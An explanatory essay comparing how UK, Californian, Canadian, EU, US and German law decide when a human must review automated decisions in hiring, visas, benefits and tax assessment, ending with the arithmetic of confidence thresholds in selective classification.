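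The larger change is that employers no longer have to fit one of the three exceptions, as they did under the old article and still do under the EU's current one. They can now consider other legal grounds, including their own legitimate interests. The ICO describes the reform as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*). Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) points out that the EU has not relaxed its rule, so an employer hiring in both London and Berlin may need two procedures.

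The safeguards in Article 22C are largely the three rights that EU law attaches to its exceptions: to obtain human intervention, comment on the decision and contest it. The employer must also give people information about the decision.

Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for special category data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion. If a decision rests even partly on such data, software may make it alone only on the basis of explicit consent, a contract, or a legal requirement or authorisation, according to the ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The contract and legal routes also require a substantial public interest, which few private employers could show for an ordinary vacancy.

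A hiring tool can receive such data even if the employer doesn't ask for it. An applicant who explains that she needs extra time in a test because of a disability has supplied health data, and the stricter rule would apply if the tool used it in her score. According to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*, when an advertising system infers a health condition and uses that inference, the ICO treats it as special category data, even if the inference is uncertain. If the same reading applies to hiring, an employer could not freely automate rejections with a behavioural test that infers health conditions.

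Article 22D allows the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval, to make regulations describing cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A minister could therefore specify whether a glance at a red score is enough.

### Whether the employer really chooses

The ICO says it is ultimately up to employers to choose between meaningful human involvement and automation with safeguards. This is mostly right under the new law. An employer that uses no special category data no longer needs an exception to automate its rejections, but it still needs a legal ground for using applicants' data and must comply with discrimination law.

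The employers in the study, however, often did not provide all the safeguards because they thought humans were involved in their decisions, when in fact managers gave low-scoring candidates no meaningful review. An employer can choose between human involvement and the safeguards only once it knows which of its decisions are automated.

Many of the employers that do know will lean towards automation because it costs less. If a tool marks 600 of a vacancy's 1,000 applicants red, reading those 600 applications for six minutes each takes 60 hours. If the employer openly automates the rejections and 5% of the 600 ask for a human, reviewing those 30 applications takes three hours, though the employer must also pay for notices and explanations.

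Applicants have no say in which decisions a human reviews, and a review they request after being rejected may come too late. A manager who reads an application three weeks after the software rejected it may agree that the candidate deserved an interview, but the job may already have gone to someone else.

Employers may also want to combine the two, with managers reading the green applications and software rejecting the red ones. This seems lawful if the red candidates get the safeguards. But the ICO wants employers that use meaningful human involvement to apply it consistently to all candidates within a hiring stage, which a combined procedure would not do. Final guidance could usefully settle whether the safeguards are enough.

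The ICO has so far relied on persuasion. It wrote to 16 organisations that were probably automating decisions about candidates, and they committed to act on its recommendations, according to the ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026). DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) treats the ICO's study as a strong signal that enforcement may follow. The ICO also expects suppliers to review how they design and market their tools. When it audited several suppliers in 2024, it found that many did not intend employers to use their scores to make decisions, though employers could do so.

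### A draft and a code still to come

The ICO opened a consultation on its draft guidance on the day it published the hiring study. The consultation closed on 29 May. An early edition of *Technology*, the ICO's publication timetable, listed the final version for spring 2026, but by July the ICO had moved it to winter 2026. In late November, the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still described the final guidance as forthcoming. Employers therefore have a new law, a draft interpretation of it, and the old guidance, which the ICO will withdraw once the new version is final.

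Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making, but the code is not likely to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The code should carry more weight than guidance, because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases. In October the regulator, now called the Information Commission's Office, asked for evidence about AI agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the responses will help shape the code.

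### California's privacy rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) also uses human involvement to set the scope of its rules. The rules cover "automated decisionmaking technology" that businesses use for significant decisions about people, including hiring. Technology meets this definition if it replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning the business uses its output to decide without human involvement. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027.

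The definition sets out what the human has to do. As Faegre Drinker (2025) and Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* describe it, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output together with other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

The manager in the ICO's example might meet the requirements on knowledge and authority but would fail the one on analysis for the red candidates. California's rules would then probably split the applicants as Britain's do, covering the red rejections but not the green candidates whose answers the manager had read.

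The CPPA's earlier *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that the reviewer uses as a primary factor. Under that wording, the rules could have applied to green candidates too, avoiding the split, and a business could not have escaped them by having a manager read the answers. They would also have covered many more tools, including ones whose users review every case carefully. The agency dropped the wording from the final rules.

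The National Law Review notes that a business can now stay outside the rules by providing enough human involvement. Otherwise, people can ask how it used the technology to reach a significant decision about them and, in some contexts, opt out. The agency has defined adequate review, but the business decides whether to provide it and is the first to judge whether it has.

### California's law on firing

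The California legislature itself decided when a human must review automated decisions to discipline or fire employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. If an employer relies *primarily* on a system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision.

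National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and identifies an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer checks the employee's file and finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer cannot fire her based on the software's output.

The reviewer in this example had the file. The law also lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with only the data behind the output, and the timecards alone would have confirmed that the employee was absent. Uber's investigators in Kraków had the same difficulty when they judged drivers without speaking to them. The law accepts witness interviews as evidence but does not require the employer to hold any.

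An employer that relied primarily on a system to make a decision must tell the employee in a separate written notice, confirm that a human corroborated the output, and name someone to contact. The employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. These duties apply only if the employer relied "primarily" on the system, and the law does not define that word, as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out. The employer therefore makes the initial decision about whether it needs a human to corroborate the output.

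California's legislature placed the burden of proof on the employer, which makes it riskier for an employer to give a self-serving account of how it used an automated system. Once the authorities show that an employer used such a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the law. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal put a similar burden on Uber. California's civil penalty is only $500 per violation, although courts can order other remedies. The drafts collected in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an earlier version of the bill would have let workers sue for damages, but the final text leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

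The law does not cover hiring. A broader bill with the same nickname would have covered it and protected independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Newsom vetoed that bill in October 2025. He called its restrictions overly broad and said the privacy agency's rules already covered part of the problem, as Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. He wanted to see how well those rules worked before adding more, but he signed the narrower bill three months before businesses had to comply with the agency's rules. California employers can therefore still choose whether a human reads a job application, but from July 2027 they will need a human to corroborate a dismissal based mainly on software. A union can waive that requirement through a collective agreement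 that does so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management in another way.

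## Operators and suppliers who classify their own systems: Canada and the EU AI Act

A California employer that dismisses someone is the first to judge whether it relied "primarily" on software. Canada's federal departments also judge their own systems, but they must answer a long questionnaire, calculate a score and publish the result. The score determines whether a human must make the final decision. In the EU, the supplier of an AI system may conclude that its product is not high-risk, and the AI Act's human oversight rules then do not apply to it.

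### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's rules are in the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. It was issued by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative policy for the federal government. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers both systems that make administrative decisions and systems that only help an officer make them. A department therefore cannot avoid the directive by having an officer sign each decision, as operators have tried to do with Article 22 of the GDPR.

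Before using a system, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current version, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026), has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. They cover data (up to 55 points), the impact of the decision (52), the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover measures that reduce the risk, such as consultations and audit trails. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system falls into.

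| Impact level | Score | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| I (little to no impact) | 0–25% | Software alone |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | Software alone |
| III (high) | 51–75% | A human only |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | A human only |

The score bands are those of May 2026, and the last column follows the directive's 2023 edition. A consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the dividing line between levels II and III. It added that people should take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system at the two lower levels, and should review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness at the upper levels. Under the May 2026 guidance, higher levels still require more human involvement.

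The level also determines who must review and approve the system. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, outside experts must review systems at level II or above, but the department chooses the experts. Under the 2023 edition, a level III system also needs approval from the department's most senior civil servant, and a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

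### How a system drops from level III to level II

Suppose a department wants software to decide grant claims, and its answers to the risk questions add up to 95 out of 169 points, or 56%. That score puts the system at level III, so a human must make the final decision on every claim.

The department then answers the questions about mitigation. If it earns at least 80% of the 77 points, which means 62 or more, it may deduct 15% from its risk score:

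95 × 0.85 = 80.75, and 80.75/169 ≈ 48%.

The system is now at level II, and the software may decide claims alone. The deduction lowers the system from level III to level II for any risk score from about 86 to 99 points. Above that range, the system stays at level III even with full marks for mitigation.

Departments can earn mitigation points for useful work. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024), a draft of the questionnaire, includes questions about testing data for bias, recording changes to the model and logging when staff override the system. Under this formula, logging overrides can help a department do without an officer who reads the claim, although a log is no substitute for one. Many of the questions also have a "will you" form for systems still being designed, so a department can earn points for plans. It has to complete the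 assessment again before the system goes into use, to confirm that the answers describe what it built.

The department could reach level II without any mitigation if its risk answers scored 11 points lower. Several of the impact questions depend heavily on the department's judgment. It rates the decision's likely effect on people's rights, health and economic interests on a scale from "little to no" to "very high", and explains each rating in its own words. Two honest officials could easily disagree about whether losing a grant for three months is a moderate or a high impact.

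Departments that do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for measures it cannot confirm. It is incautious for risk questions, because a department that does not know how long the effects of a wrong decision last will score lower than one that knows they last for years.

The online tool also makes it easy to see which answers matter, because it calculates the score as the user fills it in. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) found this unusual among the impact assessments it compared. An older version of the tool, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, invited departments to use it as many times as they needed. This helps a team learn early which features make its system risky. It would equally help a team find the easiest way to score below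 51%, and the directive requires departments to publish only the final results.

### What the published assessments show

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses software to sort overseas applications for visitor visas by complexity. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares IRCC's published assessment with what applicants write on Reddit.

IRCC's assessment put the system at level II. The software can find an applicant eligible without an officer's involvement, but only officers can refuse an application. An officer also checks whether each eligible applicant is admissible to Canada. Officers do not see the rules the software applied or the results of its analysis, which should make them less likely to defer to it. IRCC keeps more human involvement than level II requires. The directive's rule on final decisions would not prevent it from automating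 refusals too, as long as an updated assessment still put the system at level II.

The department rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", because the software only sorts applications, automates only favourable findings and complies with the law. That rating is fair for people whom the software approves, but less convincing for everyone else, because the sorting also affects how the department handles their applications.

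Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five immigration forums, about 5% of them from groups specifically about visitor visas. Applicants compared experiences to work out why officers had refused them and how long others had waited, in some cases more than a year. One was trying to bring her parents over before she gave birth. The posts show that waiting can be a serious harm in itself, and Das and colleagues conclude that the assessment does not adequately capture this harm. However, people with bad experiences are probably more likely to post, and the posts don't show that the software caused any particular refusal or delay.

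Outsiders can read IRCC's score but can rarely check it. Only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long written answer, and many of the documents behind the mitigation answers are not public. The National Research Council, a federal research agency, reviewed the system and praised its method as simple and clear. It suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept its decision trees because they are easier to explain. The reviewers mainly examined the modelling, not how officers reach decisions. Under the 2024 draft of the directive, experts would also review the impact assessment and its supporting documents. This would be a real improvement if the experts were willing to dispute individual answers.

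A system at level I does not need even that review. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes one such system, which uses machine learning for Employment Insurance work. It scored 30 points for risk (about 18% on the present scale) and 29 for mitigation. The department was not entitled to a deduction, but the system was at level I without one. The department therefore had no duty to arrange a peer review, notify clients or put a human in the loop, though officers do recalculate a file if the client inquires about it.

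Neither assessment contains evidence that a department adjusted its answers to reach a lower level, and two cases cannot show how often this happens. The federal AI register, published in November 2025, does not show this either. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed the register's 409 entries and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The entries focus on technical capabilities and tend to leave out the human discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that the systems require. They usually do not show which outputs an officer examines.

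One partial check would be to collect all the published scores and see whether an unusual number fall just below 51%, or whether mitigation scores cluster just above 62 points. A cluster would be suggestive, but with few systems near the line it could also arise by chance. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that Canada has changed the scoring method, which makes it harder to compare scores over time.

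### How a system becomes high-risk in the EU

The EU legislature decided more of this itself, and its rules don't require anyone to score a system. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or part of the safety equipment of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment, as some medical devices do. A system is also high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and visa applications.

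For systems on the Annex III list, however, Article 6(3) has an exemption that the supplier applies to its own product. The supplier may treat the system as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned forms into structured data;
- improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
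- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The "fit" scores that British employers described to the ICO would therefore almost certainly be high-risk in the EU. So would SCHUFA's credit score, even if it is only preparation for the lender's decision.

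Tools that organise information are harder to classify. Since 2018, IRCC has used Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that condenses visa files into simplified views. According to Das and colleagues, immigration lawyers complained that officers sometimes relied on the condensed information without reading the full application, and that the reasons for refusal were generic. IRCC replies that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions. An EU supplier of an AI system that summarises visa files could plausibly call this a preparatory task. But if the summary left out a letter from the applicant's employer, the officer might refuse the visa without knowing the letter existed.

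Under the EU AI Act, a supplier that considers its system exempt must write down why before selling it, and show this assessment to regulators if they ask. Regulators can reclassify the system and fine a supplier that misclassified it to avoid the rules. So that regulators know which systems have been exempted, the Act requires suppliers to enter them in an EU database, along with the ground for the exemption.

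The European Commission proposed abolishing this registration duty in its 2025 Digital Omnibus on AI, a companion to the proposal on data law that would amend Article 22. Suppliers would still have had to keep the assessment on file. The Parliament and the Council appear to have kept the duty in the final text but reduced the information suppliers must submit. The duty is probably the most useful part of the arrangement for outsiders, because a journalist or a competitor can question an exemption only if they know the supplier has claimed it.

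### Oversight that has to be possible

If a system is high-risk, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The supplier must also help them stay aware of automation bias. These rules require that people be able to intervene, but not that they review each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has its own exceptions in policing and migration.

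Under Article 26, the operator must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system's performance, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them. It may otherwise organise its staff as it chooses.

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act do not set a minimum share of outputs that a person must examine. A benefits agency that uses a high-risk system to assess 5,000 claims a week could therefore have officers read every claim before a decision takes effect. It could also send them only the 250 claims that the system marks as doubtful, or have one trained supervisor watch a dashboard and stop the system if refusals suddenly increased. In the last arrangement, nobody might read any of the claims. Whether that is enough would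 depend on how large the risks are and what the supplier's instructions require.

In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 14 of the AI Act calls for a human on the loop, whereas lawyers often read Article 22 of the GDPR as calling for a human in the loop. Systemic oversight, Gaube and colleagues' term for studying results over weeks, can reveal that the system treats one group badly. It usually comes too late for the people already refused, so an operator may also need live supervision.

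This flexibility is sensible because the same Act covers exam marking and border control, and a fixed quota of reviews would be too high for some systems and too low for others. However, it leaves the operator, guided by the supplier, to write the routing rule. An EU operator of a high-risk system has more detailed duties about the quality of its oversight than a Canadian department at level III but, unlike the department, usually has no duty under the AI Act itself to have a human make the final decision. It may still have that duty under the GDPR or a special law such as the Platform Work Directive.

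Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an operator uses the output of an Annex III system to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The operator must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not apply to systems that manage critical infrastructure, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide for such an explanation. Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights organisation, focused on this right in a study of people's remedies against AI decisions.

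The right also covers decisions that a human made with the system's help, as under the Platform Work Directive, but it doesn't entitle the person affected to a second decision. It also depends on how the supplier classifies the system. If the supplier has exempted the visa summariser from the high-risk category, a refused applicant has no right under Article 86 to learn what part the summary played, and the authority has no duty under Article 26 to tell the applicant that it used the summariser.

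None of these duties on suppliers and operators applies yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in late July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products now begin on 2 August 2028. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's client alert, records that the Parliament endorsed the amendments on 16 June and the Council adopted them on 29 June. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it is probably of little use before December 2027 because it relies on the same definition of high-risk.

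### The US federal rule

US federal agencies also classify their own systems. Under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, but an agency may determine in writing that a particular use does not meet the definition.

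For high-impact uses, a US agency must test the system, assess its impact, monitor it, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. The agency's chief AI officer may waive any of these requirements for a given system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency reports waivers to OMB and publishes a summary. A Canadian department that wants fewer duties has to reach a lower score, whereas a US agency can accept that its system is high-impact and still waive human oversight.

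### Knowledge of the task and interest in the result

The best argument for self-classification is that the organisation closest to the work knows most about it. IRCC knows what its officers see on their screens and what happens to an application that the software does not approve. A central regulator would have to learn this for each system, and would probably be slow. A team that has to answer 106 questions may also notice problems while they are still easy to fix, which is less likely if somebody else fills in the form.

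But the organisation has an interest in the result. If the department in the earlier example receives 100,000 claims a year and an officer needs ten minutes for each, level III requires nearly 16,700 hours of work a year, or about ten full-time officers. At level II it can avoid most of that work. Officials can reach level II without lying, by choosing "moderate" whenever they are unsure between "moderate" and "high". Some will choose "high" instead, since a cautious score protects them if the system later goes wrong, but they rarely have a budget for the extra reviewers.

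Operators and suppliers also lack some of the knowledge needed to classify their systems. A department knows its own procedure, but applicants know better how a refusal or a year's wait affects them, and they do not fill in the questionnaire. EU suppliers know even less about these effects. A supplier knows how its model works but may never see how a benefits office uses it, and it has a commercial reason to tell customers that the product is exempt. Operators may also base decisions on scores that the supplier never meant for that purpose, a risk the ICO found with hiring tools. The AI Act covers part of this problem, because an operator that puts an exempted system to a high-risk use takes on the supplier's duties, but the operator must first recognise that the use is high-risk.

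Canada could reduce the conflict of interest and still use departments' knowledge. The Secretariat already tells departments to have documentary evidence for their answers ready on request. It could draw a random sample of assessments each year, ask another department to score the same systems from that evidence, and publish the differences. The sample should include level I systems, because no outside expert has to review those.

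## German tax assessment: a statute that sets the routing rule

In 2017, Germany allowed its tax offices to assess income tax without an official looking at the return, and began requiring random checks. The Fiscal Code, the general law on tax procedure, lets software choose which other returns officials examine, though an official or the taxpayer can also have a return examined.

Tax offices run by the 16 states administer income tax. A taxpayer files a return, and the office replies with a notice stating the tax due. Section 155(4) of *The Fiscal Code of Germany* allows software to issue, correct or cancel this notice by itself, using the return and information the office already holds. It may do so only if nothing in the case gives cause for an official to handle it. Legal 500 notes that an automated notice has full legal effect and that the taxpayer can appeal against it like any other.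 Article 22 of the GDPR permits these automated decisions under its exception for decisions authorised by law.

A tax office should normally let taxpayers comment before it departs from their return to their disadvantage, but it may skip this step for automated notices. This makes it more important that taxpayers can call in an official beforehand.

### The taxpayer's field

If a return can lead to a fully automated notice, section 150(7) requires the form to include a field for information that the taxpayer thinks an official should consider. Under section 155(4), filling in this field is itself a reason for an official to handle the case, so the taxpayer does not first have to convince anyone that the case is unusual. A woman who lets a flat to her brother at a low rent could explain the arrangement there, and an official would have to consider it before the notice goes out, though the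 official could still disagree with her.

The field takes effect before the software decides, so it can prevent a wrong tax notice, whereas the right to human intervention under the GDPR and the new British rules applies after the decision.

It does not help taxpayers who don't know about a mistake, and those who are cheating have no reason to use it. Section 150(7) also treats data that employers, insurers and other bodies send to the tax office as the taxpayer's own statements, unless the taxpayer enters something different. If her insurer reports the wrong amount and she leaves the field blank, the law treats the wrong figure as hers.

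The law sets no limit on the use of the field, and it would defeat the purpose of automation if everybody used it. Most people probably have little reason to use it, since they want their refund quickly and an official is likely to take longer than the software.

### Chance, software and officials

Even before full automation, German tax offices had to choose what to check because officials had little time for each return. *Steuervollzug und Prüfung der Steuereinnahmen* reports that federal and state auditors found officials had 20 minutes or less per return in 2006, and that the situation had not improved since. Schmidt (2021), in *Automatic Data (Further) Processing by the German Tax Administration*, describes earlier selection methods based on a case's significance for tax, the taxpayer's income and locally chosen items.

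Section 88(5) now allows the authorities to use a "risk management system", software that judges which returns need further investigation. The system must meet at least four conditions:

- chance selects a sufficient number of cases for comprehensive review by officials;
- officials review the cases that the system flags;
- officials can select cases for comprehensive review themselves;
- the authorities regularly review whether the system is achieving its objectives.

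Random selection can find errors that the system's criteria do not cover. If the software looks for unusually high expenses, it will not flag a nurse who forgets to claim for her commute, but an official reading the whole return may notice that she lives 40 kilometres from her hospital. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* describes the German system as one designed to prevent tax evasion, so the system may not look for mistakes that make taxpayers pay too much. Yet tax offices must also investigate facts that favour the taxpayer, as the German parliament's research service points out (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2026).

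The Code does not define a "sufficient" number for income tax returns, but the constitution may impose a minimum. *97. Berliner Steuergespräch*, Berliner Steuergespräche's record of a discussion about tax audits of businesses, includes the argument that equal treatment requires a certain number of audits of a defined intensity.

The duty to review flagged cases is meant to ensure that they reach an official, which the EDPS warned against taking for granted. But the Code requires a *comprehensive* review only for returns selected at random or by an official. An official who receives a flagged return may check only the flagged item. Thüringer Finanzministerium's *Bilanz der Thüringer Finanzämter 2025*, the annual report on the tax offices in the state of Thuringia, presents this as a benefit of the system because staff can be limited to checking particular points. If the software flags a man's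 travel costs but his mistake is in his rental income, the official may miss it.

Officials may also know things that are not in the return. One who has just assessed a wholesaler may realise that a restaurant bought far more food than its declared sales would suggest. Because officials are free to select cases, that official can act even if the software does not flag the restaurant's return. But the Code does not guarantee that the official will come across the return in time or have an hour to spare for it.

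Thuringia's tax offices made 831 visits in 2025 to settle difficult questions that could only be answered on site, such as whether a room at home qualified as an office. They estimate that the visits brought in about €2.9 million in additional tax, or roughly €3,500 per visit. Staff chose these cases because they were difficult, so the result cannot be used to estimate how many errors automated notices contain.

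The regular review is meant to catch faults in the criteria. If parliament changes a deduction, or taxpayers learn what triggers a check, the system may keep flagging the wrong returns. An official working through individual cases is unlikely to notice, but comparing flagged returns with the random sample can reveal the problem. If officials had to correct 20% of flagged returns and 19% of randomly selected ones, the system would be selecting hardly better than chance. The Code leaves this review to the authorities that run the system and does not specify how often they must do it or require them to publish the results.

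### Why the criteria are secret

Section 88(5) forbids publishing the system's details if doing so could jeopardise consistent and lawful taxation. Suppose the software flagged every claim for travel costs above €3,000. Someone with real costs of €1,800 who knew this could claim €2,990 and, at a tax rate of 30%, save €357. If 100,000 people did this, the state would lose €35.7 million a year, and the software would flag none of them for their travel costs.

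Random selection makes it riskier to keep a return just below the threshold, because the return may still be picked by chance. But a small sample may not deter many people, so the authorities have good reason to keep thresholds secret. Secrecy probably works better against someone who files a single return than against a tax adviser, who files hundreds and can see which ones lead to questions.

Because the routing rule is secret, outsiders cannot check, for example, whether it sends single parents to an official more often than their errors justify. Even the kind of software is hard to establish. The University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems* describes machine-learning models that predict risks in German tax returns, but the Code does not mention machine learning, and the secrecy clause makes the description difficult to verify. Flagging a return also raises different legal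 questions from not flagging it, and Feldhaus treats the two decisions separately in *Die Finanzverwaltung und ihre Algorithmen*, a study of the legal limits on both rule-based and learning systems. Taxpayers will probably notice that a return was flagged when the office asks for receipts, but they get no sign of a decision not to flag it.

Critics objected to the secrecy while the law was still a draft. Lutter and Kreth (2015), two tax court judges writing on behalf of judges' associations, argued that it shifted too much power from the legislature to the executive. They also criticized the secret instructions that the highest tax authorities may issue under section 88(3) on how far offices should investigate categories of cases. The trade union ver.di pointed out that such instructions could also determine which cases nobody examines.

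In a statement to the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, Brandt objected on constitutional grounds to general rules that exclude or restrict checks without regard to the individual case. In his view, the authorities must establish the facts so that the state receives exactly what it is owed.

The random sample partly answers Brandt, because every category of return faces some checks, provided that the draw includes them all. It does not answer Lutter and Kreth. The legislature required a sample, but the states' highest tax authorities settle the details in consultation with the federal finance ministry. An authority could meet the four conditions on paper with a very small sample and a review every ten years, and the public might never know.

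The authorities could probably disclose more without helping anyone to cheat, since the clause covers only details whose publication could do harm. Publishing the error rate that officials find in the random sample would not reveal a threshold. The size of the sample is more sensitive, because a very low figure might encourage people to risk cheating. Tax offices can also be open about their use of random selection. Under section 149(4), they may use automated random selection to order people with tax advisers to file early, and the order must give this as the reason.

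### How many returns the software handles alone

The share of returns assessed entirely by machine differs considerably between states. In 2025, Thuringia's offices assessed 202,156 employees' returns this way, about 38% of the total for employees, according to the Thüringer Finanzministerium. In the general category, which includes business owners, farmers and landlords, the figure was 31,230 returns, or about 12%. Together these were roughly 28% of the 822,377 assessments in the two categories.

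In Baden-Württemberg, a much larger state, the share of income tax cases was 12.61% in 2022, 12.88% in 2023 and 15.93% in 2024, according to Finanzministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025).

Paper returns do not explain the gap, since taxpayers in both states file nearly four-fifths of their returns electronically. Some of it may come from differences in the years covered, the mix of taxpayers or the method of counting. The states may also use different thresholds, even though under the Code they are supposed to apply tax law consistently across the country. The published figures do not show which of these factors explain the gap.

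A high share of automated assessments also doesn't show whether a system works well. Baden-Württemberg's average processing time fell from 63 days to 50 in 2024 as automation increased. In Thuringia, the average for employees' returns rose by almost six days in 2025, to 41.4 days, which the ministry attributes to changes in filing deadlines. Automation is partly meant to speed up processing, but these averages also depend on when returns arrive and how many staff are available.

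Accuracy is harder to judge because Thuringia's chapter on automated assessment does not report how many returns were selected at random or what officials found in them. The state's offices received 101,755 objections in 2025, nearly 15,500 of them about a property tax reform, but the report does not separate objections to automated notices from the rest.

State audit offices can see more of the tax administration than the public can. Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg's *Umgang der Steuerverwaltung mit Verlusten bei den Einkünften aus Kapitalvermögen* (2025) found the processing of cases involving investment losses unsatisfactory and recommended that German banks send their loss certificates to the tax authorities electronically. Officials can also handle such cases badly, so the finding does not show that the software is at fault. But the audit does suggest a limit on automated selection, since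 software cannot compare a declared loss with a certificate it does not have. Such an audit examines one subject at a time, so it cannot replace regular figures from the random sample.

### Returns that the tax office prepares

The tax authorities are now changing the taxpayer's role. In February 2026, Bavaria's finance ministry announced that from 1 July selected groups across Germany would receive a completed return on their phones, with a preview of the notice. The authorities prepare the return from data they already hold, typically on wages, pensions and insurance. The taxpayer can change it or submit it with one click.

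Steuertipps' *Steuererklärung* (2026) warns that people who receive a finished return will tend to assume it is complete and may miss deductions the tax office does not know about, such as work expenses or payments for help in the home. Steuertipps sells software for preparing tax returns, so it has an interest in discouraging the one-click version. The concern is still plausible, because the taxpayer is now reviewing a system's output and may defer to it as officials do.

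For a pensioner whose only income is a state pension, the prepared return may well be right, and sending it with one click saves an afternoon's work. But anyone who sends it unread will also leave blank the field addressed to an official. An official will then see the return only if the software flags it, it is selected at random, or a member of staff picks it out.

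## Breast screening and other systems whose own score selects the cases

German tax offices must examine some randomly chosen returns as well as those their software flags. Many other systems send a case to a human only when the software's confidence score for its own answer is too low. Computer scientists call this selective classification. It directs scarce staff time to the cases the software is most likely to get wrong, as long as those cases get low scores.

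### What a threshold does

Let x be a case, ŷ(x) the software's answer and c(x) its confidence in that answer. The supplier or the operator chooses a threshold, τ, and the routing rule is then:

- if c(x) ≥ τ, the answer ŷ(x) takes effect;
- if c(x) < τ, the software abstains and a human decides.

Two quantities describe the result, as Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) explain in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Coverage, P[c(x) ≥ τ], is the share of cases that the software handles alone. Selective accuracy, P[ŷ(x) = y | c(x) ≥ τ], is the share of those cases in which its answer matches the correct one, y. The wrong decisions that no human sees, as a share of all cases, are therefore

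coverage × (1 − selective accuracy).

Suppose a higher threshold cuts the share of cases the AI decides alone from 90% to 60% and raises its accuracy on those cases from 95% to 98%. Errors that no person sees fall from 4.5% of all cases to 1.2%, but staff have to decide 40% of cases instead of 10%.

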